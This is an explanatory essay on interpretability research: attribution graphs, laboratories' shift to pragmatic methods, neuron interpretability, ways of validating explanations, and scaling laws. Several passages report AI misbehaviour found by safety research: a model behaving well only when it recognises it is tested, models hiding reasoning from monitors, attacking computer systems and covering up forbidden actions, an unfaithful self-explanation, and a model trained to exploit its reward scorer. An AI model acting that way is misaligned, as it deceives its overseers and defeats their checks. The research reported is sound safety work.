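A list of features does not show how they produce an answer. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's blocks of neurons from their inputs. Its 30 million features can therefore stand in for the neurons. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls these features together with the rest of the model a "replacement model".

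For a given prompt, the team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They made it like this:

1. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active.
2. They added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement model and the real one. They copied the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, from the real model and held them fixed.
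3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They deleted features and links that made little difference, and grouped similar features by hand.
5. They suppressed or swapped some of the features in the real model, to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two sets of features working in parallel. One set dealt with rough sizes. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. The other set dealt with last digits. A feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

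When asked how it had got 95, the model described a different method, the one children learn at school. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate part of its training. The model's explanation was therefore poor evidence of its mechanism, at least in this case.

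The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is strong evidence, because the team predicted a specific wrong answer and got it. They didn't find out how the model detects that a citation calls for addition.

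Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also can't show steps that work by changing where the attention heads attend, because they treat attention as fixed. One crucial step was of this kind when they asked the model for the opposite of "small".

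### Two laboratories lower their aims

By late 2025, some researchers who had hoped to explain whole models no longer thought this was the best use of their time. Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock-arithmetic network, led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December the team announced that it was moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it called pragmatic interpretability (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team would choose a practical problem in AI safety, try the simplest method first, and judge any method by whether it helped.

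Disappointing experiments with sparse autoencoders were part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reduce the error for a given number of active features, and realized afterward that nobody knew how small the error needed to be. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. A classifier built from a few clear features generally handled unfamiliar data no better than one trained in the ordinary way, contrary to what the team had expected. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget something also went badly.

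Nanda, Engels and colleagues contrast this with a success at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behavior. But the model had become good at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Years of work on autoencoders had not produced a better method for this purpose.

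The DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for. Autoencoders revealed, for instance, that models have features that indicate whether they have information about a named person or thing. The team also says it can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would succeed with more time. But it lists several obstacles, including self-repair, superposition spread across layers, and an error in the autoencoders that "shows no signs of going away". Models also now work through long chains of text and use other software, so an explanation of one predicted word covers much less of what they do. The decision reflects the team's priorities more than a judgement about what is possible, since the team wanted results within about ten years.

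Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favors work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

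### Turning activations into text

According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving easier than explaining mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though his team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to explain a model's activations in English. They train two copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation into a passage of English, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that passage. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a paragraph in place of the list of features. Researchers therefore don't have to interpret features, whose outputs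 "don't speak for themselves" (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

The method has already been useful. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations showed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings independently. On a benchmark in which AI agents have to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the translations than without them.

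The translations could still be wrong, because training rewards English from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, whether or not that English is true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the whole practical turn, objects that the translator can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative during training, across three models. But even a perfect translation would only describe what an activation contains at one moment. It wouldn't explain how the model computed it, as the graph for 36 + 59 partly does.

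Anthropic has other ways to read activations and hasn't dropped the older ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the J-lens, a tool that reads out concepts from the middle of a model with one fixed calculation per layer. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* introduced a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### Were the neurons legible all along?

Cammarata thinks the field gave up on neurons too early, though he helped make the case for doing so. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, in which later neurons could recover the car feature from the dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Another famous neuron responded to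 both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now believes it detected a V shape that they share.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense. He kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

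For language models, he offers a different explanation of strange neurons, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and gains others that build on it. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these functions were unrelated. This resembles Saphra's argument that people misread a structure when they ignore how it developed.

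Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, can produce large positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts the two ends, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages, and whether that is one job or two is largely a matter of taste.

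Cammarata's employer, the startup Goodfire, published more systematic tests in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set out three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be hopeless. They might have had no identifiable role, responded to too many different things for a short description to cover, or fired unpredictably. The team tested a newer Qwen model:

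- **Few activations matter much.** Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
- **Most neurons have one dominant role.** The team traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped the results. Most neurons had a single group or one that far outweighed the rest, though some did have several unrelated roles.
- **Descriptions predict firing.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team silenced a neuron and filled in values guessed from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, in the range where the neuron fires strongly.

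The last result is the most impressive, because a vague label couldn't supply the right values word by word. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds. A description as loose as "American states" might separate text that activates a Colorado neuron from random text, without indicating whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies to the 2.9% too, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of lost training. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Goodfire had held talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership.

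Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at a different company, Anthropic, also found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons were easier to interpret than earlier research had assumed. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods.

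### What each side counts as understood

Cammarata's essay excited some readers, including one researcher who called it a major moment in scientific history. Others were much less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

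It is hard to see how anyone could measure a figure like 0.01%, but it contradicts Cammarata's 90% less than it seems to. Cammarata counts a neuron as understood when someone can say what it does and how its various responses are related, whereas Hilton is asking how much of the whole model's working anyone can explain. The Visual6502 team had names for most of the wires in their chip and still had to work out how it carried out an instruction. Similarly, someone could correctly label every feature in the graph for 36 + 59 without knowing how the rough sum and the last digit combine to give 95.

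The largest network that Hilton's center, the Alignment Research Center, has fully understood so far has 32 weights. The center put substantial effort into one with 432 and couldn't fully understand it. Hilton wrote that researchers have spent too little time on "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding enormous ones. By the standard of full understanding, a model with 3% of its neurons unexplained is far from understood. If it has a million neurons, 30,000 are unexplained, and any of them might matter in a case nobody has tried.

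In the blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts it used. People wanted to reverse-engineer models mainly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. A description that holds for ordinary text may fail for gibberish, malicious prompts, or a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The blogger proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt alone does. Goodfire's published scores mostly measure how well neurons are predicted, so they don't show whether its explanations pass this test.

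Cammarata accepts some of the criticism. He says people have taken his claims too far, and he leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter, which is probably the main question still in dispute. His retrained image network shows that neurons can look tangled for reasons other than superposition, but it doesn't show that a language model never uses a pattern across thousands of neurons to represent something that no single neuron does. If models rarely do this, researchers can study neurons directly and skip the imperfect replacement, but if they do it often, a good description of every neuron would still miss much of what the model represents.

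### What researchers can now do

The strongest results are in controlling what models do. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words are often active before it starts the second line. In 25 poems, they artificially activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point. The model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, and often built the rest of the line to lead up to it. The subtraction that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior under testing also changed what the model did, though the researchers understood very little of its internal workings.

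Researchers can explain the mechanisms of some single behaviors in outline. For example, they have identified the parts a model uses to add 36 and 59, described what each does, and correctly predicted what happens when one is swapped. But such accounts are heavily simplified, and the method produces a satisfying one only about a quarter of the time. They are also better at predicting the effects of interventions than the model's response to a new prompt. Nobody is close to explaining the mechanism of a whole model, even by the more generous standard, since descriptions of neurons leave out the attention heads.

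These methods reveal little about why a model developed as it did, because most of them start from the finished network. Cammarata's retraining experiments are an exception, although the clearest ones concern images. Shone and Dunlap made a start with language models by comparing each neuron before and after extra training, which helped them find the neurons behind a behavior the training had added.

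Assurance about a model is the hardest thing to get from reverse-engineering. In *Interview: Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, Nanda said that models are too messy for him to see a realistic way to the "robust guarantees" some people want from interpretability. Looking inside a model can at least show that an assurance is false. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

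## How can anyone tell whether an explanation of a network is right?

An explanation of a network can be clear, fit every experiment the researchers ran, and still be wrong. For instance, the experiments behind the coset account of reorderings also seemed to support that account on a network it couldn't describe. Researchers can test a method on something people already understand before relying on it to explain something nobody understands.

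### A radio and a microprocessor

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, noticed that his field seemed to understand less as it published more. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he tested the field's approach on a problem with a known solution by imagining how biologists would try to repair a broken transistor radio.

They would buy many identical working radios, sort the hundred or so parts by shape and color, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find a wire whose removal stops the music, then find the long metal rod it leads to and name the rod the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory would find a graphite part that some radios need instead. The two parts are presumably antennas for different wavebands, and the laboratories would argue until somebody found the switch that selects between the two parts.

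These findings would all be true, and they would help if the radio had a burnt-out part, because a blackened part looks different from a good one. They wouldn't help if the radio was out of tune, because a badly adjusted part looks normal and has the right connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix it, because engineers describe circuits in a standard language that gives the key values of every component. Researchers who study networks have all the values. But what a network does depends almost entirely on its tuning, so a list of which parts matter leaves out even more than it would for a radio.

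Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retold the story for neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real experiment of this kind on the simulated 6502 that enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs. They had the chip load three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behavior. They counted each transistor switching on as a neuron firing. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, which gave them a far more complete record than any neuroscientist had.

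Jonas and Kording also knew what a good answer looked like. A processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in registers. It adds them with an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead toward this description.

| Analysis | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
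| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store a bit and some that invert a signal | The chip has only one type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it carries out instructions |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and others stopped only some games | No transistor is specialized for a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
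| Look for transistors that switch together | Pairs had little connection, but large groups did | Brains give similar results, although the chip's parts interact very simply |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The method missed some real influences and reported a false one |
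| Summarize all 3,510 transistors with six signals | Some signals followed the chip's clock or its switches between reading and writing memory | This is true, but says little about how the chip processes information |

The removals were the most misleading. Each transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and one might matter for a single game only because that game happens to need a certain carry while it loads. A neuroscientist who found such a transistor might mistakenly call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The tuning to brightness was probably also incidental, because brightness and the transistors' activity both change from one stage of a game to the next.

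Most of the study's results were true, but they didn't add up to an account of how the chip works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording partly agree, since they think the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it.

### Objections to the chip experiment

An obvious objection is that a processor isn't a brain. Brains are noisy, have many redundant parts and do far more at once, and a typical neuron has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but reply that most of them should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of part, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change anything in it. That is a good reply for methods meant to work on any complicated system, but a weaker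 one for methods that rely on something special about brains, and no single experiment could rule out those methods.

Using games as the test is a more serious problem. Loading a game exercises much of the processor at once, so removing a transistor can't reveal which operation it serves. Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more from removals if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. Their experiment is therefore as much a reason to be wary of broad tasks as of removals. A neuroscientist can seldom get an animal to use only one ability, but network researchers can choose any input they like. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, could study a language model working only on 36 + 59.

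*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) reports a better experiment, on a small network produced by evolutionary search to play *Space Invaders*. The network takes in 12 numbers that summarize two frames of the game and picks one of six actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for people.

The first test silenced one neuron at a time, and the neuron numbered 0 seemed to contribute almost nothing. The next test cut one connection at a time, and the most damaging cut was to the loop through which neuron 0 feeds its output back to itself. Removing that loop ruined the network's play, but removing the whole neuron, loop included, hardly affected it.

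Fakhar and Hilgetag removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among partners. Suppose a network has two neurons, and either one alone is enough to earn 100 points. Removing just one changes nothing, so removing them one at a time makes both look useless. But if both are missing and are restored in random order, the first adds 100 points and the second adds nothing, so each contributes 50 on average. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network they studied.

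This answers only part of the worry about removals. A network with N parts has 2ᴺ possible combinations of parts, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample them at random even for their tiny network. Nobody knew the right ranking in advance, because the network had evolved. A ranking also doesn't show what a part does, so the researchers had to study the network's internal workings separately to learn that the crucial connections let two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

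In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) sees an advantage in nobody knowing how a trained network works. People who know how a chip works may steer an analysis toward that answer without noticing, or design methods that find only the tidy mechanisms they expect. She proposes that researchers apply a tool to a trained network, state the resulting hypothesis, and then run an experiment that could disprove it. If the hypothesis fails, they can't blame unrecorded activity, as they could in a brain study, because they have recorded the whole network.

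Lindsay's paper only proposes such tests, but she reviews some that others had run. Several found that highly selective neurons matter much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed. Another study found that a popular way of comparing two systems' activity was sensitive to features unrelated to what the systems computed. She also cites the philosopher Carl Craver, who wrote that people often can't tell the pleasure of understanding something from the pleasure of misunderstanding it.

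### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested a great many spots without accounting for those that would seem to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that network researchers have a similar problem. Their equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper lists earlier studies in which researchers analyzed such networks as if they had been trained and still got plausible results from sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits, and maps of which parts of an image influenced the output.

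The paper's own experiments used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property, such as whether a review is favorable, from a network's activations. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. The *Dead Salmons* team also trained probes on 100 randomized copies of the network, and calculated

p = (1 + the number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + the number of random copies).

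If three of the 100 copies match the real network, p is 4/101, about 0.04. A small p means a random network would rarely do as well. With only twenty copies, p can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can take little compute.

The team tried this on three tasks:

- **Favorable or unfavorable film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers came closer.
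- **Parts of speech.** Here BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies, by much less than they beat guessing.
- **The latitude and longitude of places.** In a small model called Pythia, the initial representations of the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Randomized layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers slightly improved it.

Probes can succeed on random networks because the input itself has structure. Even a random network gives each word a distinct pattern of activity, so a probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network learned to work it out. Comparing a trained network with random ones separates what training added from what was already in the text.

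If researchers can also give sensible labels to the features that sparse autoencoders find in an untrained language model, then sensible labels are poor evidence that a trained model uses its features. Some experiments avoid this problem. For example, Lindsey and colleagues changed the year a model predicted for a journal by swapping a last-digit feature. An untrained network couldn't produce this result because it can't predict the year.

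### Planted answers

An interpretability method should find nothing in a random network. Researchers can also test a method on a network built to carry out a known program. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each letter occurs, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then apply the method to the compiled network and compare the result with the program.

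A method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to work on a trained one. Success is weaker evidence, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a set of test networks from 2024, was designed to reduce this difference. Each network was trained to follow a known circuit, so its weights look more like those of an ordinary network. But people still chose the circuits, so the test can't show whether a method would find a mechanism that nobody would have thought of.

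Audits of language models are closer to the situation that worries developers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training. They asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but didn't have its weights or training data, failed.

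The result suggests that access matters a lot, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Later in 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent play the same game. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' English translations of activations also helped agents on a similar benchmark in 2026.

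An audit measures whether people can find a trait, not whether they can explain the mechanism behind it. It also checks only for the trait that someone planted, so a team that finds it may have missed others that nobody knows about. A trait that developers add in a short round of training may also be easier to find than one that develops on its own.

### Eighty-five circuits in one tiny network

All these tests assume there is one right answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could single out its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

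Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It could compute the answer in several ways, including these:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible subset of the network to see whether it could do the task alone, and found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

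They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose someone thinks a certain neuron represents "A or B" in the first formula. They run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, record that neuron's activation, and then substitute the recorded value while running the network on 0 and 0. In the formula, "A or B" is now 1 while "A and B" is still 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1. The neuron passes if the network's output matches the formula's after every such swap.

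Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way and found 159 arrangements that passed every test, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiments with hidden layers of different sizes, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one reading.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for real networks. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little behavior to match. When the team trained networks to do up to four logical tasks at once, fewer explanations fit. Also, a circuit that can do a task alone may not be how the whole network does it. The team did find 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also tiny and the task was easy. Still, Méloux and colleagues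 point out that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should be able to explain why.

More thorough experiments can help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. The table shows what happens when the input is 1.

| | No intervention | A forced to 0 | B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
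| Real network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation that uses only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation that uses only B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation that uses both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three explanations fit. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and both are wrong. Forcing each neuron to 0 in turn rules both out. McGrath and colleagues found similar backups in language models, but researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose them.

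### Mappings that can fit anything

Interchange interventions are part of a more general approach called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables in such a way that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Because many neurons may jointly represent a variable, researchers usually train the mapping instead of choosing neurons by hand.

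Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, by working out what the input was, calculating whatever the algorithm requires, and choosing activations that make the network give the matching answer.

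They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then have one give something to the other. The model has to name the person who receives it. They tested a simple algorithm that tracks the order in which the names occur. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm matched language models perfectly on interventions held back from training, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

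When Sutter and colleagues instead allowed only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, they got close to a perfect match only after the model had finished training. As training went on, simpler and simpler mappings became good enough. So a match is evidence for an explanation when the mapping is simple, and it is stronger evidence if the same kind of mapping fails on a random network.

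Researchers have strong evidence that networks represent some things in ways that no linear mapping can recover, so allowing only linear mappings means missing these. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. They note that the proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists, and that such a mapping would be an extreme case of overfitting, so it might work only on the inputs used to build it. Requiring mappings to work on inputs quite different from those might therefore exclude many of the bad ones.

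### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. Critics argued that a method based on causal abstraction could activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and change what the network does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, pointing out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but always give the same predictions.

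The comparison works only if the rival explanations of a network agree everywhere, and they may agree only on the cases that someone has tried. The two possible rules behind the odd late fee agreed only on the cases tried, and a company that never changed its rate could use either. Similarly, any explanation that works in familiar conditions is enough for a developer who wants to adjust one behavior there, but not for someone who wants assurance about unfamiliar conditions, where the explanations might disagree.

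Other researchers hold that a network really carries out one particular algorithm and that the goal is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that they need identifiability even more than the pragmatists do, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm if the evidence fits several. Both groups would benefit if researchers reported every explanation that passed their tests, not just the one their method happened to produce.

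### Checks for an explanation

Nobody should expect early, exploratory work to meet strict standards, because its purpose is to produce ideas worth testing. Once someone claims that an explanation is right, the experiments with chips, salmon and tiny networks suggest checking that:

1. The method has found answers that other people planted, without its users knowing them in advance.
2. The same analysis gives a clearly worse result on a network with random weights.
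3. The explanation predicts what will happen when researchers change parts separately and together, including which wrong answer the network will give.
4. It still works on inputs quite unlike the ones that suggested it.
5. Any mapping between activations and concepts is too simple to do the task by itself.
6. Its authors have looked for rival explanations and run an experiment on which the rivals disagree. If several survive, they report them all.
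7. They say how much of the behavior the explanation leaves out.

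## What can engineering achieve when the mechanism is unknown?

Engineers often have to settle on a design before anyone can explain how it works. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, studied how they do this in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), using five cases from American aviation between 1908 and 1953. In one, an inventor named Davis designed a successful wing without a theory to explain why it was good. Vincenti argued that engineers apply scientific discoveries but also have to produce knowledge that science doesn't supply.

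### Forty-eight propellers

One method is parameter variation, in which engineers systematically change the features of a design and measure the results. Vincenti's example is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. Engineers already had a theory that treated each slice of a propeller blade as a small wing. But they had to correct it for interference and other effects, and *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* called the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory".

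Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes the first round of tests. He chose five features to vary:

- the pitch, which is how far a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved like a screw through wood (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter)
- whether the pitch is the same all along the blade
- the width of the blade (narrow or wide)
- its outline (nearly straight or tapering)
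- its driving face (flat or curved)

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The team carved a pine propeller three feet across for each one and ran it in a wind tunnel, measuring thrust, torque, wind speed, turns per second and air density. They converted the results into coefficients that apply to a propeller of any size, and plotted them against V/ND, where V is the airspeed, N the turns per second and D the diameter.

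Durand shows how a designer would use the charts. Suppose an airplane flies at 72 miles per hour, 3,000 feet up, with an eight-foot propeller shaped like model 1 that turns 20 times a second. The airspeed is 105.6 feet per second, so V/ND is 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66. At that value the chart for model 1 gives a thrust coefficient of 0.00685. The thrust is the coefficient times the air density, D² and V²:

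0.00685 × 0.071 × 64 × 11,152 = 347 pounds.

A second chart gives the torque, which the designer can use to calculate that the propeller needs 89.5 horsepower and turns about 74% of it into useful work. The designer can repeat the calculation for other models and pick the one that best suits the engine.

This method doesn't require knowing how the air flows around the blade. It still relies on theory, because the rule for scaling results from a model to a full-size propeller comes from physics. Durand checked that rule by testing one shape in four sizes, and he and Lesley later compared models with five full-size propellers in flight. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), they eventually tested 125 propellers, and aircraft engineers used the resulting catalog for many years. The catalog let engineers predict and control performance, but only for propellers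 that resembled the ones in it.

### Scaling laws

Developers of neural networks use the same method. They train a series of models that differ in a few chosen features, measure the loss of each on new text, and fit a formula. Simon and colleagues report that within one family of architectures, the final loss depends in a predictable way on the amount of computing, the amount of data and the size of the network. Each relation is a power law. For computing it has the form

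L = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a and b are constants that developers find by experiment.

In an invented example, a developer trains one small model with 10¹⁸ operations and another with 10¹⁹. Their losses are 4.0 and 3.6, so ten times the computing multiplied the loss by 0.9. If this scaling law holds, a model trained with 10²² operations, a thousand times as many as the second model, should have a loss of 3.6 × 0.9³ = 2.62. The developer can therefore judge whether the large model is worth its cost before paying for it. According to *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), scaling laws have also been central to deciding how to divide computing between a larger model and more training data.

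Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give a complete grid much like Durand's. They trained 35 small language models on children's stories, with seven widths and five limits on how many neurons in a layer could be active at once. Each layer has 256 × M neurons, of which at most K are active. The formula that fitted best was

L = 1.696 × M⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ × K⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵.

For M = 32 and K = 8, the formula gives a loss of 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 = 1.44. The measured loss was 1.466, less than 2% higher, but that model was one of the 35 used to fit the formula, so the match doesn't test how well the formula forecasts new cases. For M = 128, twice the largest width tested, the formula predicts 1.37. However, at M = 64 and K = 8, nearly 23% of the neurons had stopped responding to anything, compared with 3.5% at half the width. If that trend continues, the wider model could do worse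 than predicted.

A scaling law also predicts very little about a model's behavior. The loss is an average over a huge number of words, and two models can reach the same average by doing well on different ones. The developer who forecasts a loss of 2.62 still doesn't know whether the model will write working programs or flatter its users. Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent, either. Simon and colleagues write that no current theory can robustly predict the exponent from the data and the architecture in realistic cases, so developers have to measure it, as Durand had to measure thrust.

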